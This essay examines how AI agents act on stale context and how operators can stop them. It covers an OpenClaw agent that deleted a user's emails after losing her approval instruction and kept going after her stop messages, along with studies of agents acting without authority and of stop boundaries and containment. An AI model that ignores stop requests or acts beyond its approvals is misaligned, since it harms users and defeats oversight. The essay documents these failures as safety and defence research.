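Yue had used the agent on a small test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox as well and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost this instruction. If so, it still had the goal of tidying the inbox but not the instruction to wait for her approval. Forgetting a prohibition is particularly harmful because the agent can still act on its goal, whereas an agent that forgets the goal itself will probably do nothing useful.

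The screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

None of her messages matched OpenClaw's built-in stop command. The OpenClaw code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the earlier version halted a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". A message containing only "stop" should have worked, but OpenClaw treated anything else as ordinary conversation. Depending on its settings, it could hold such messages until the current run ended, so the model may not have received hers while it was still clearing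 the inbox.

OpenClaw's developers responded by adding more stop phrases. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three of Yue's messages and equivalents in several other languages. The whole message must still match a listed phrase, and "stop deleting my emails" is not on the list. By default, OpenClaw now passes other messages to the model at its next step, so a stop request in different words still depends on the model complying.

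Much of the story depends on Yue's account. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* reports that the outlet could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. The screenshot supports the times, messages and commands. If Yue was using an unmodified version, the old code explains why the messages didn't stop the run.

The role of compaction is less certain. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She told another user she might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out yet, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A leftover instruction could have contributed to the incident even if compaction did remove her condition.

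The agent's own explanation doesn't settle the question. In the exchange reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. The agent replied that it did, and that it had violated the instruction. Her question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer whether or not the original was still in its context. In the same reply, the agent said it "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", which leaves open how many she could recover.

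Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent also said it had written the approval rule into its memory file, which survives compaction. But the model still has to follow the rule. If the agent had only had permission to read the director's email, it couldn't have deleted anything even if it forgot the rule.

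## Checking that context is current before acting

At step 3 of a long run, an agent reads a configuration file. At step 17, a colleague raises a timeout in that file from 30 to 60 seconds. At step 31, the agent saves its edited copy of the whole file, which still contains the 30-second timeout. This overwrites the colleague's change without an error message, a problem programmers call a lost update.

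A version number can stop an agent from overwriting a colleague's edit. Suppose the file was at version 12 when the agent read it, and the colleague's edit made it version 13. The harness saves the agent's copy with a conditional write, which includes the number 12 and succeeds only if the file is still at that version. Because the file has changed, the file store rejects the write, and the agent has to read the file again and redo its edit. Unlike a lease number, which shows whether a newer worker has taken over, a version number shows whether the file has changed since the worker read it.

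### Why re-reading leaves a gap

The agent could instead re-read the file at step 30, which would reveal the edit from step 17. But someone could still edit the file while the model is producing the write. At 0.1 changes an hour, the chance of a change in a ten-second gap is about 0.03%, compared with 55% over eight hours. Re-reading therefore removes most of the risk when changes are unrelated to the agent's work. It helps less when one event prompts both the change and the agent's action, or when an attacker times a change to fall within the gap.

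Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested checking before writing with scripted infrastructure operations on a database. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as without checking. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of checked writes were unsafe, while 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe in one busy setting. The program in that test wrote within about a millisecond of checking, whereas a model that does its own re-reading leaves a gap of seconds in which a change can occur.

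A conditional write has no such gap, because the database checks and writes in one operation. But it protects only the object that the operation covers. In another test, a program was supposed to delete an artifact only if no other job referred to it, and the references were in a separate table. A condition on the artifact's own record allowed an unsafe deletion in all 100 trials. Also checking the reference table worked if the new reference was already saved, but failed in all 100 trials in which another program was still adding it. Making both programs take the same lock first fixed the problem completely and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

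Code has the same problem, because an edit to one file often depends on several others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built STORM, which accepts an agent's write only if no file the agent has read has changed since. If *S* is the set of files it has read, the rule is

version observed(*g*) = current version(*g*) for every file *g* in *S*

When STORM rejects an agent's write, it returns the file's current text, the differences and a list of other outdated files. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

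With Claude Sonnet 4.6, four agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 66.4% for a single agent and 63.8% for agents that worked on separate copies and merged them later. But with the two other models tested, the single agent did slightly better than STORM on average. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference came from the version check, because STORM's agents could see one another's changes as they worked.

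A check made at write time can't catch a decision that involves no write. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that read a support ticket and passed its judgement to another agent just as the ticket changed. This kind of failure occurred in 3% of the test's sessions. The first agent's harness should attach the ticket's version to the judgement so the receiving agent's harness can check whether the ticket has changed.

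### When a change is harmless

A version check blocks an action after any change to the record, even if the change is irrelevant. Suppose an agent is about to promote a validated data snapshot, and someone adds an audit note to the snapshot's record. The version rises from 17 to 18, so the check blocks the promotion, although the snapshot is still fit to promote. A condition on the relevant facts, such as "validation passed and not yet promoted", would allow it.

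Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,600 harmless changes. The version check blocked 80% of the actions, and the condition on the facts blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe write in the cases the conditions were written to cover. The researchers also tested five hazards that the conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval. The condition let all five through, while the version check stopped three and missed the two in which the change was in another table. A version check is therefore the safer default unless someone can list the facts that matter, in which case a condition is better.

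The harness should record the version number. When the models had to supply it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the harness recorded it. The unsafe writes occurred when a model gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. Phi-4-mini, the worst of the three small open models in the main test, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals.

The wording of a refusal also affects whether models retry an action that a change has made unsafe. Models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

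### Costs and blind spots

| Mechanism | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time on a fact | Re-reading facts that have not changed | Changes before the expiry time |
| Notice of a change | A watcher for every source | Changes the watcher can't detect, and notices the model ignores |
| Re-reading before a risky action | An extra tool call, and often a model call | Changes between the reading and the action |
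| Conditional write | Refused work, and a service that supports it | Facts outside the condition |
| Transaction over several tools | Extra code for each tool, and delayed actions | Anything outside the transaction, and actions nobody can undo |

An expiry time should depend on how often the fact changes. If λ is again the rate of random changes and *p* is the acceptable chance of using an outdated fact, the agent should re-read the fact after

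*t* = −ln(1 − *p*) / λ

If the acceptable chance that a fact has changed since it was last checked is 5%, a fact that changes on average once every 10 hours expires after 31 minutes, and one that changes once a year expires after about 19 days. *NORA* (2026), which describes a research agent, gives 24 hours as an example of when a saved checkpoint becomes stale. That would be far too long for the fact that changes every 10 hours.

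Notifying agents of changes works well with strong models. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran service tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed while the agent was preparing an action. Each model had 36 such runs. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the action without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, those counts fell to 1 and 0. The count for Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, fell only from 26 to 15. In 12 of those 15 runs, the model had sent the action together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive.

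Giving the models a status tool was less reliable than sending them notices. GPT-5.6 Sol usually checked the tool and acted without authority only twice, but Sonnet 5.5 checked it in 12 of 36 runs and acted without authority in 22.

### The October 2026 benchmark

A notice leaves the old text in the agent's context. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) tested whether correcting that text works better. Its benchmark uses 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents.

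The benchmark saves the documents as files and replaces one or more of the necessary sentences with a plausible false version, such as one with a different year. The agent can search and read files but can't run programs. As soon as it has read the false text into its history, the benchmark restores the original file. The agent has recovered if its final answer matches the restored file.

The comparison covered four strategies:

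- leave the history as it is;
- add an alert that names the changed file;
- provide a tool that shows the old and new text, and block the final answer until the agent has used it;
- use Concord, the proposed system, which repairs the history.

Concord records which file each passage in the history came from. When a file changes, Concord finds the passages taken from that file. It corrects small differences in place, but if the difference is large, it removes the old passage and prompts the model to read the file again.

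| Strategy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| History left as it is | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Alert | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Tool showing the differences | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| For comparison, files never changed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Concord also used 46.4% fewer tokens than the difference tool across the three models. But agents didn't always act on its alerts. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

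The perfect score may overstate Concord's reliability, because 40 successes in 40 tasks are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%, and the benchmark included only changes that Concord could detect. The prototype detects only edits made through its own editing tool, so it would miss a colleague's edit in another program. It also doesn't correct summaries or plans based on the old text. If an agent has already concluded that an order doesn't qualify for free shipping, correcting the price threshold doesn't change that conclusion. A file can also change while the model is writing its next action, so an agent with a repaired history still needs conditional writes.

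### From the 2025 study to transactions

Security researchers call the period between a check and the action that relies on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study devoted to such gaps in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong reviewed 66 office, banking and travel tasks by hand and found a possible gap in 56. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o.

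Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53 out of 66. An automatic monitor detected only 14% of the gaps in the agent's own plans. The third defence combined two tool calls into one, with no model step between them, and shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences, the reported share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 plans out of 66 unless it counts only what the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. If so, the number of vulnerable tasks fell from about eight to five.

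*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) still found only two papers devoted to these gaps. Other researchers were applying transactions to the problem, which databases use to make several changes succeed or fail together. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole agent task as a transaction. The task commits only if it meets its conditions, and otherwise its changes are rolled back or compensated for.

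Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built *Atomix*, a system of this kind. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email. It records everything the agent read and changed. Once the agent is done, Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish. If something the agent read has changed by then, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email. Otherwise, it sends the email.

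Atomix sent no emails in 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, and in a separate test it sent all 500 valid ones. A system that only tries to undo actions afterwards sent 400 of the invalid emails, because a sent email can't be undone. However, Atomix depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 invalid ones.

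Transactions were not clearly better than simpler checks at preventing conflicts. In a test that combined four agents, competing changes and injected faults, 84% of runs ended without an error with Atomix, which uses transactions, compared with 82% with a system that rechecks what it read and retries, and 67% with no protection. The difference between 84% and 82% was not statistically significant. Rechecking rejects more finished work than Atomix does, but Atomix needs about 17 lines of code for each tool.

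No system outside the tools can make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If Atomix, the system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, releases two emails and the second fails, the first has already been sent. Atomix can only limit the retries and record what was sent. When an agent books a hotel, the hotel receives the reservation before the transaction commits, so a cancelled booking may still incur a fee.

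### Web pages, emails and devices

Most web pages have no version number that an agent can send with a click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the model was planning. In one task, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the click. All ten agents bought at the higher price. Three agents that selected page elements by identity, instead of by screen position, avoided clicking on advertisements that had moved in the way. Selecting by identity didn't help when the price changed, because the agent still had the correct button.

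The researchers then gave one agent a monitor that records changes to the page during planning and cancels the click if there are any. With the monitor, the agent took no wrong actions in the 14 test cases, while a warning in the prompt made no difference. The page could still change undetected for about 0.13 seconds before the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. The researchers did not measure how often the agent still finished its task, and a page with rotating advertisements could interrupt it constantly. If a seller accepts orders with a maximum price, the agent should set one, because the seller then checks the price as it takes the order.

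Sending an email can't be made conditional either. A harness can record the latest message in a conversation and block a reply if a newer message has arrived, but another may still arrive between the check and the send. Sending emails last, as Atomix does, at least keeps later failures in the same task from making them wrong.

With a physical device, the state may change continuously. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate how long an approval will remain valid:

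validity in steps = distance from the safe limit / recent change per step

A system can estimate how long an approval will stay valid by dividing the remaining distance to a limit by the recent rate of change. If a network may lose at most 10% of its packets, now loses 6%, and has been changing by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. If the action arrives after eight steps, the system replaces it with a safe fallback. In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals had become wrong after eight steps. With the estimate in use, the range fell to between 0% and 1.8%, though part of that gain may come from blocking more actions. The method fails if the state jumps suddenly, and it was not tested on physical equipment. Where possible, the device's own controller should enforce the limit, since it has the latest reading.

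### Approvals that lapse

A person who approves an action does so based on the facts on the screen. If those facts change before the agent acts, the person hasn't approved the action under the new facts. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security faults that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after a later change. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve running a script, and OpenClaw would still run it after someone had rewritten it.

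An approval record should therefore identify exactly what the person approved. In *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), the record contains a hash of the approved item, the version of the approval policy and the steps that led to the action. Only a separate program holds the credential for the action, and it refuses to act if any of these differ from the record. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also makes approval depend on the surrounding facts, so if a person approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. Each approval works once, so a retry can't pay the invoice again.

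A version check alone doesn't detect withdrawn permission. In coding tasks by Santos-Grueiro, the owner withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read it, while the code stayed the same. With only a version check, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 runs. When permission was checked at the moment of publication, they published to production in none of the 12 runs and used a test site for which they had separate permission in 11.

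Checking the approval and the version separately can also go wrong. Suppose approval 3 was given for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version, then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still valid and version 8 is current, so both checks could pass, although no valid approval covers version 8. The system has to check that the same approval is both valid and tied to the current version.

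If every change voided every approval, people would have to approve the same thing repeatedly and would probably stop reading it. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow an earlier approval to be reused if the policy is the same, the relevant facts match exactly after formatting differences are removed, and the reviewer is still entitled to approve. They tested the scheme by reconstructing records of past decisions, not in a working approval system.

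### Late results

A sub-agent's result can arrive after the situation has changed. The harness can decide what to do with it in this order:

1. *Discard* it if nobody wants the task any more. If the sub-agent has already sent or changed something, keep a record of that.
2. *Apply* it if the task is current, the authority is valid and every fact it depends on is unchanged. Use a conditional write, since the facts may change again.
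3. *Offer it as advice* if some of those facts have changed but the result may still be useful. Label it with the version it describes, and require a new check before anyone acts on it.

Suppose the log reader finds a memory leak in release 41 after release 42 has gone live. The finding is still useful if 42 contains the same code, but the log reader's recommendation to roll back should not be applied. Since some models tend to use old values even when the new one is in their context, the harness should keep such advice short and put the current release number next to it.

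This rule requires each result to list the facts it depends on. If a sub-agent returns only a paragraph of text, the harness can't check those facts, so it should treat the result as advice.

### Resuming a paused session

The latest save of a session is not always the right one to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a document whose version at checkpoint A was approved, but whose later edit, saved at checkpoint B, failed a required check. The agent should resume from A if that approval still applies.

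The harness should first check that the requester still wants the work, because the other checks are unnecessary if they don't. The agent's own notes can't confirm this, so the harness should look for a cancellation, a newer request or a passed deadline. After a long pause, it should also ask the requester.

Next, the harness has to get current permissions from the services that issued them. *Agent libOS* (2026) has a sensible rule for starting a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint. The system rechecks every permission and drops any actions that were waiting to run. It also removes permissions that have expired or been revoked, so restoring an old checkpoint can't bring them back.

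The harness must then find out what happened to any action that was in progress when the agent paused, since running it again could repeat its effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the intended result already exists before retrying.

The agent should check facts last. Re-reading everything in a long history would be slow, so it can re-read what its next action depends on and mark the rest as unconfirmed. Conclusions it drew before the pause should also be rechecked or marked as unconfirmed, along with the facts behind them.

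### The release monitor with conditions

When the release job ordered the rollback at 13:00, it could have included a condition for the deployment system to check as it carried out the order.

| Condition | State at 13:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2% of requests fail | 2.5% fail | Rollback goes ahead |
| Release 41 is live | Release 42 is live | Deployment system refuses |
| Deployment record unchanged since 09:00 | Changed at 11:00 | Deployment system refuses |

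The error rate was current and correct, but it belonged to a different release. The rollback operation in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark has the same weakness, because it requires that the service be unhealthy but not that a particular release be live. The third condition would have worked here, but it would also have blocked a justified rollback of release 41 if someone had corrected a typo in the record at 10:00.

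After the refusal, the agent must not replace "41" with "42" and try again. The operator asked it to watch release 41, so the number is part of the goal, and only the operator can change it. A system that repairs context automatically might mistake the number for an outdated fact and update it.

The condition also depends on an accurate record of which release is live. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a gate that enforces recorded state will block correct actions when the record is wrong. If the record already listed release 42 as live although its deployment had failed, the system would block a rollback of 41 that the operator needed.

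The job still needs a deadline as well as the condition. If the operator had gone back to release 41 at 12:30, the condition would have been true again at 13:00, and the job would have rolled that release back an hour after the watch should have ended.

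## How much to stop: one agent, its descendants or everything that used its output

A condition in the deployment system can block one outdated rollback. But other agents may read a wrong or outdated result and act on it before anybody notices. Stopping the agent that produced the result doesn't stop those agents, which may have valid permissions and tasks that somebody still wants done. Whoever orders a stop therefore has to decide how much work it covers.

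### Who started whom and who read what

Suppose a planner agent prepares a sales campaign for a shop. It starts worker A to forecast demand and worker B to write product descriptions. The shop's stock system separately runs a purchasing agent, which reads A's forecast and orders goods. Worker A mistakenly forecasts sales of 5,000 umbrellas instead of 500.

```
Who started whom            Who read what

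planner                     worker A's forecast
├── worker A                        ↓
└── worker B                purchasing agent
                                    ↓
stock system                order for 5,000 umbrellas
└── purchasing agent
```

| Agent | In the planner's start-tree | Produced or read the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | No |
| Worker A | Yes | Yes |
| Worker B | Yes | No |
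| Purchasing agent | No | Yes |

Recursive shutdown follows the start-tree on the left, so it would stop worker B, whose descriptions are fine, while the purchasing agent could still order the umbrellas. Following the data-use graph on the right would reach the purchasing agent but not worker B.

The reason for the stop determines which graph to use. If the shop cancels the campaign, the start-tree shows which workers the shop no longer needs. If the forecast is wrong, the data-use graph shows which agents may act on it. Some stops need both graphs, because a correct forecast becomes outdated if it was based on a campaign the shop has since cancelled.

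The system for recording agent runs described in *NovaFabric* (2026) also separates the two kinds of link. To find the runs affected by a faulty input, it follows links between causes and effects and skips links that only record delegation, because following those too would flag independent subtasks as affected.

Neither graph includes agents that don't exist yet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that halting the runs in the company's July 2026 evaluation incident did not prevent newly started agents from resuming the same activity. The boundary of a stop may therefore have to include whatever starts new agents.

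Stopping an agent can also trigger new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

### How Airlock traces a fault

Airlock, which Zhan and colleagues published in November 2026, records both graphs. Its agents hold no device credentials. They send every message, shared file and external action through a program on their machine that checks their permissions and logs each event. A central controller combines the logs from all machines.

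When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller marks as affected every agent that read it. It then marks the agents that read anything those agents produced after becoming affected, and so on. An agent that read only an earlier, correct version stays unmarked. Later turns of the same conversation also count as affected, because the agent may still have the faulty text in its context. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats all the inputs the agent received as used.

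Airlock can then stop the affected work in two ways. By default, it uses *full quarantine*, which pauses all affected work and blocks its output. The alternative, an *optimised cut*, tries to leave as much running as possible. Someone first has to specify which effects need protection, such as commands to devices. Each switch *a* that the controller could use, such as pausing a task or withdrawing one permission, has a cost *c*(*a*), which estimates how much healthy work it would stop. The controller looks for the set of switches *C* that

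minimises the sum of *c*(*a*) over *C*, and leaves no path from affected work to a protected effect

Suppose pausing an agent has a penalty of 5 and withdrawing its permission to use a lamp has a penalty of 1. If either action would close the only path to the lamp, the controller withdraws the permission.

The agents keep working during this calculation, so a new path could open. Airlock therefore blocks risky output first, waits for the machines to confirm the blocks, and updates its graph. It then lifts the blocks it doesn't need. In the main tests, it took a median of 0.18 seconds to confirm that it had contained the fault.

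### The smart-home service

Zhan and colleagues compared stopping boundaries in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplies a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule and handles a user request about every two seconds, operating a desk lamp for 30% of the requests. An automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

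In each test, the schedule contained an error. The late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, the error had typically affected 15 of the 81 tasks and caused seven faulty lamp commands. The table shows what happened next, averaged over five runs.

| What the operator stops | Faulty lamp commands | Answers affected by the faulty schedule | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
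| Nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| The faulty output at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| The planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| The planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Every device command | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| All affected work (full quarantine) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The assistant's permission to use devices (optimised cut) | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source did not prevent the faulty commands, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. Stopping the team prevented the commands by shutting down the assistant. Both forms of Airlock also prevented them and kept the unrelated automation running.

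Full quarantine did no better here than stopping the team, which also spared the automation. Tracing has a clearer advantage when a fault crosses team boundaries. In 54 runs of other workflows, stopping the team prevented every faulty effect after the alert in only 15 runs, while both forms of Airlock did so in all 54. Stopping every task downstream of the source in the workflow plan was just as safe, but it typically preserved only 38% of the healthy work at risk. Full quarantine preserved 83% and the optimised cut 100%, but that difference was not statistically significant across matched runs.

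The optimised cut kept the assistant answering, but its answers were still affected by the faulty schedule. The researchers had classed answers as effects that needed no protection. A user who relies on those answers might be better off getting no answer at all.

The cut was more useful in a separate test, in which language models prepared meeting rooms from a calendar with one wrong booking. When the error entered through the main planner, the assistant answered five of six questions correctly under the optimised cut and none under full quarantine. Neither form of Airlock allowed any wrong lamp commands or room announcements after the alert, while runs without containment produced more than 130. The models included Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, and in every run, the model that read the wrong booking accepted it.

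When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, blocking the source, worked best. It prevented every faulty lamp command and kept all 45 answers correct. Each form of Airlock averaged only nine correct answers, because its block arrived before the assistant's first read in just one of five runs. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which studies how a false claim spreads among agents, also found that late corrections are harder to make effective, because more of the agents' context depends on the error by then.

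### Stopping an effect in time

A stop prevents an effect only if it reaches the right machine first. When Airlock chooses its cut, it counts a switch as useful against an effect only if

time now + 0.05 seconds + delivery delay < earliest time of the effect

The default estimate for the delivery delay is 0.4 seconds, so the effect must be more than 0.45 seconds away. In the smart-home service, the first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the late alert, which left plenty of time.

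In the other workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable effects when the late alert arrived, so cancelling waiting commands would have helped very little. To prevent the other 75, the controller had to find the agents whose later work would produce them.

The delay estimate can also be wrong. At the busiest site, a stop command could take 2.3 seconds, almost six times the estimate. Airlock waits for confirmation before it reports that it has contained a fault, but it can't undo an effect that happens during the wait. When Zhan and colleagues added a four-second delay, a version of the cut that ignored deadlines let a faulty effect through in one of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through. A difference of one run is weak evidence that the deadline rule helps, but the reasoning behind the rule is sound.

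The delay was much longer in a test with 63 agents. Logs typically reached the central controller 27 to 91 seconds late because it couldn't process them quickly enough. Faulty effects occurred after the alert in 21 of the 22 runs, though Airlock correctly did not report that it had contained the fault. The prototype reaches its limit at roughly ten agents on three machines, but people would find it hardest to trace a fault by hand in larger systems.

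### What tracing can miss

Airlock assumes that the alert identifies the true source of the fault. Operators often notice only a symptom, such as the umbrella order, and have to work backwards. In 36 tests of this situation, Airlock ranked the symptom first and the true source second every time. Starting from the symptom prevented all later faulty effects in 27 tests. The nine failures all came from a workflow in which the original plan was wrong and had also reached other branches. Starting from every possible source would cover those branches but would stop more healthy work.

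Every read and every protected effect must also pass through Airlock. If the purchasing agent received the forecast in a private email, for example, the graph would have no link to it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which traces the actions that followed from an agent's faulty memory, describes how missing links leave some of the damage untraced and false links cause sound work to be discarded.

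Even a complete log of reads doesn't establish what an agent used. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that a log may record that an agent retrieved an item and later acted, without showing that the item influenced the action. Airlock tends to mark too much. When three coding agents revised a document together, three contributions based on an outdated version led it to mark 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board. It also kept the incident open while an agent was repairing the text.

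Finding the "least disruptive" cut depends on accurate estimates of how much work would be lost. In the main tests, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the work actually lost, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For example, the controller assumed that stopping a temporarily idle agent would lose almost no work, even if the agent had a lot of work planned.

Most of the evidence comes from 24,266 simulated runs. There were 1,832 runs on the testbed and 161 in the smart-home tests with language models. Scripted programs acted as the agents in the main testbed comparisons. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and excluded agents that try to evade the controls.

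### Stopping everything or stopping selectively

Stopping everything needs no graph, no correct diagnosis and no calculation while agents are still acting. It also avoids the risk of missing a branch. Let *p* be the chance that a selective stop misses one, *H* the resulting harm, and *W* the extra healthy work that a full stop would lose. A full stop is then better on average when

*pH* > *W*

If a missed branch would cost $500,000 and a full stop would lose an extra $2,000 of work, a full stop is better whenever the chance of missing a branch is above 0.4%. Airlock's 54 successes in 54 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, so they can't show that selective stopping is reliable enough here.

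Aviation regulators made a similar choice with the Boeing 737 MAX. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the US regulator grounded the whole fleet within days of the second crash. The cause was still unknown, so regulators had no reliable way to tell safe aircraft from dangerous ones. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

The main argument for selective stopping is that people hesitate to use a stop that does a lot of damage. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because an unnecessary stop could make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. An operator whose only option is to shut down every agent in the company may similarly wait for more evidence while the fault spreads.

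Some people will still hesitate to stop an agent even when stopping it does less harm. In Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, even though this would have been safe. After a publicity campaign, somebody stopped the same escalator within about two minutes when it trapped another rider. Training and clear authority may therefore matter as much as a precise boundary around what gets stopped.

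Some systems are dangerous to stop abruptly. A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order, because cutting the power can cause the chemical release the operator is trying to prevent. Agents that keep a hospital or power network running may likewise do more harm by stopping than by continuing with a small error.

Stopping everything makes most sense when a missed effect would be severe or irreversible, the source of the problem is unknown, or the agents may be evading their controls. It also suits a small system that is easy to restart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, says that a simple off switch can work when a system has clear boundaries and well-tested shutdown procedures. The switch may not be enough once other people and systems have acted on the outputs.

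Selective stopping is more suitable when other people depend on the unaffected work, the operator knows the source, and the system has reliable records of who read what. Without those records, a selective stop may be impossible. Lu warns that gaps in task records can force an operator to interrupt unrelated tasks.

An operator can sometimes narrow the boundary during an incident. If a short pause is safe, the operator can hold all external effects first, then release unaffected work as tracing identifies it. In the shop, this would stop the umbrella order immediately but delay worker B's product descriptions by a few minutes. The pause has to be reversible, so the harness should suspend agents and keep their state instead of killing them.

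Such a pause also needs a default for when nobody is sure whether it is needed. Since the July incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes would be far too long for a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.
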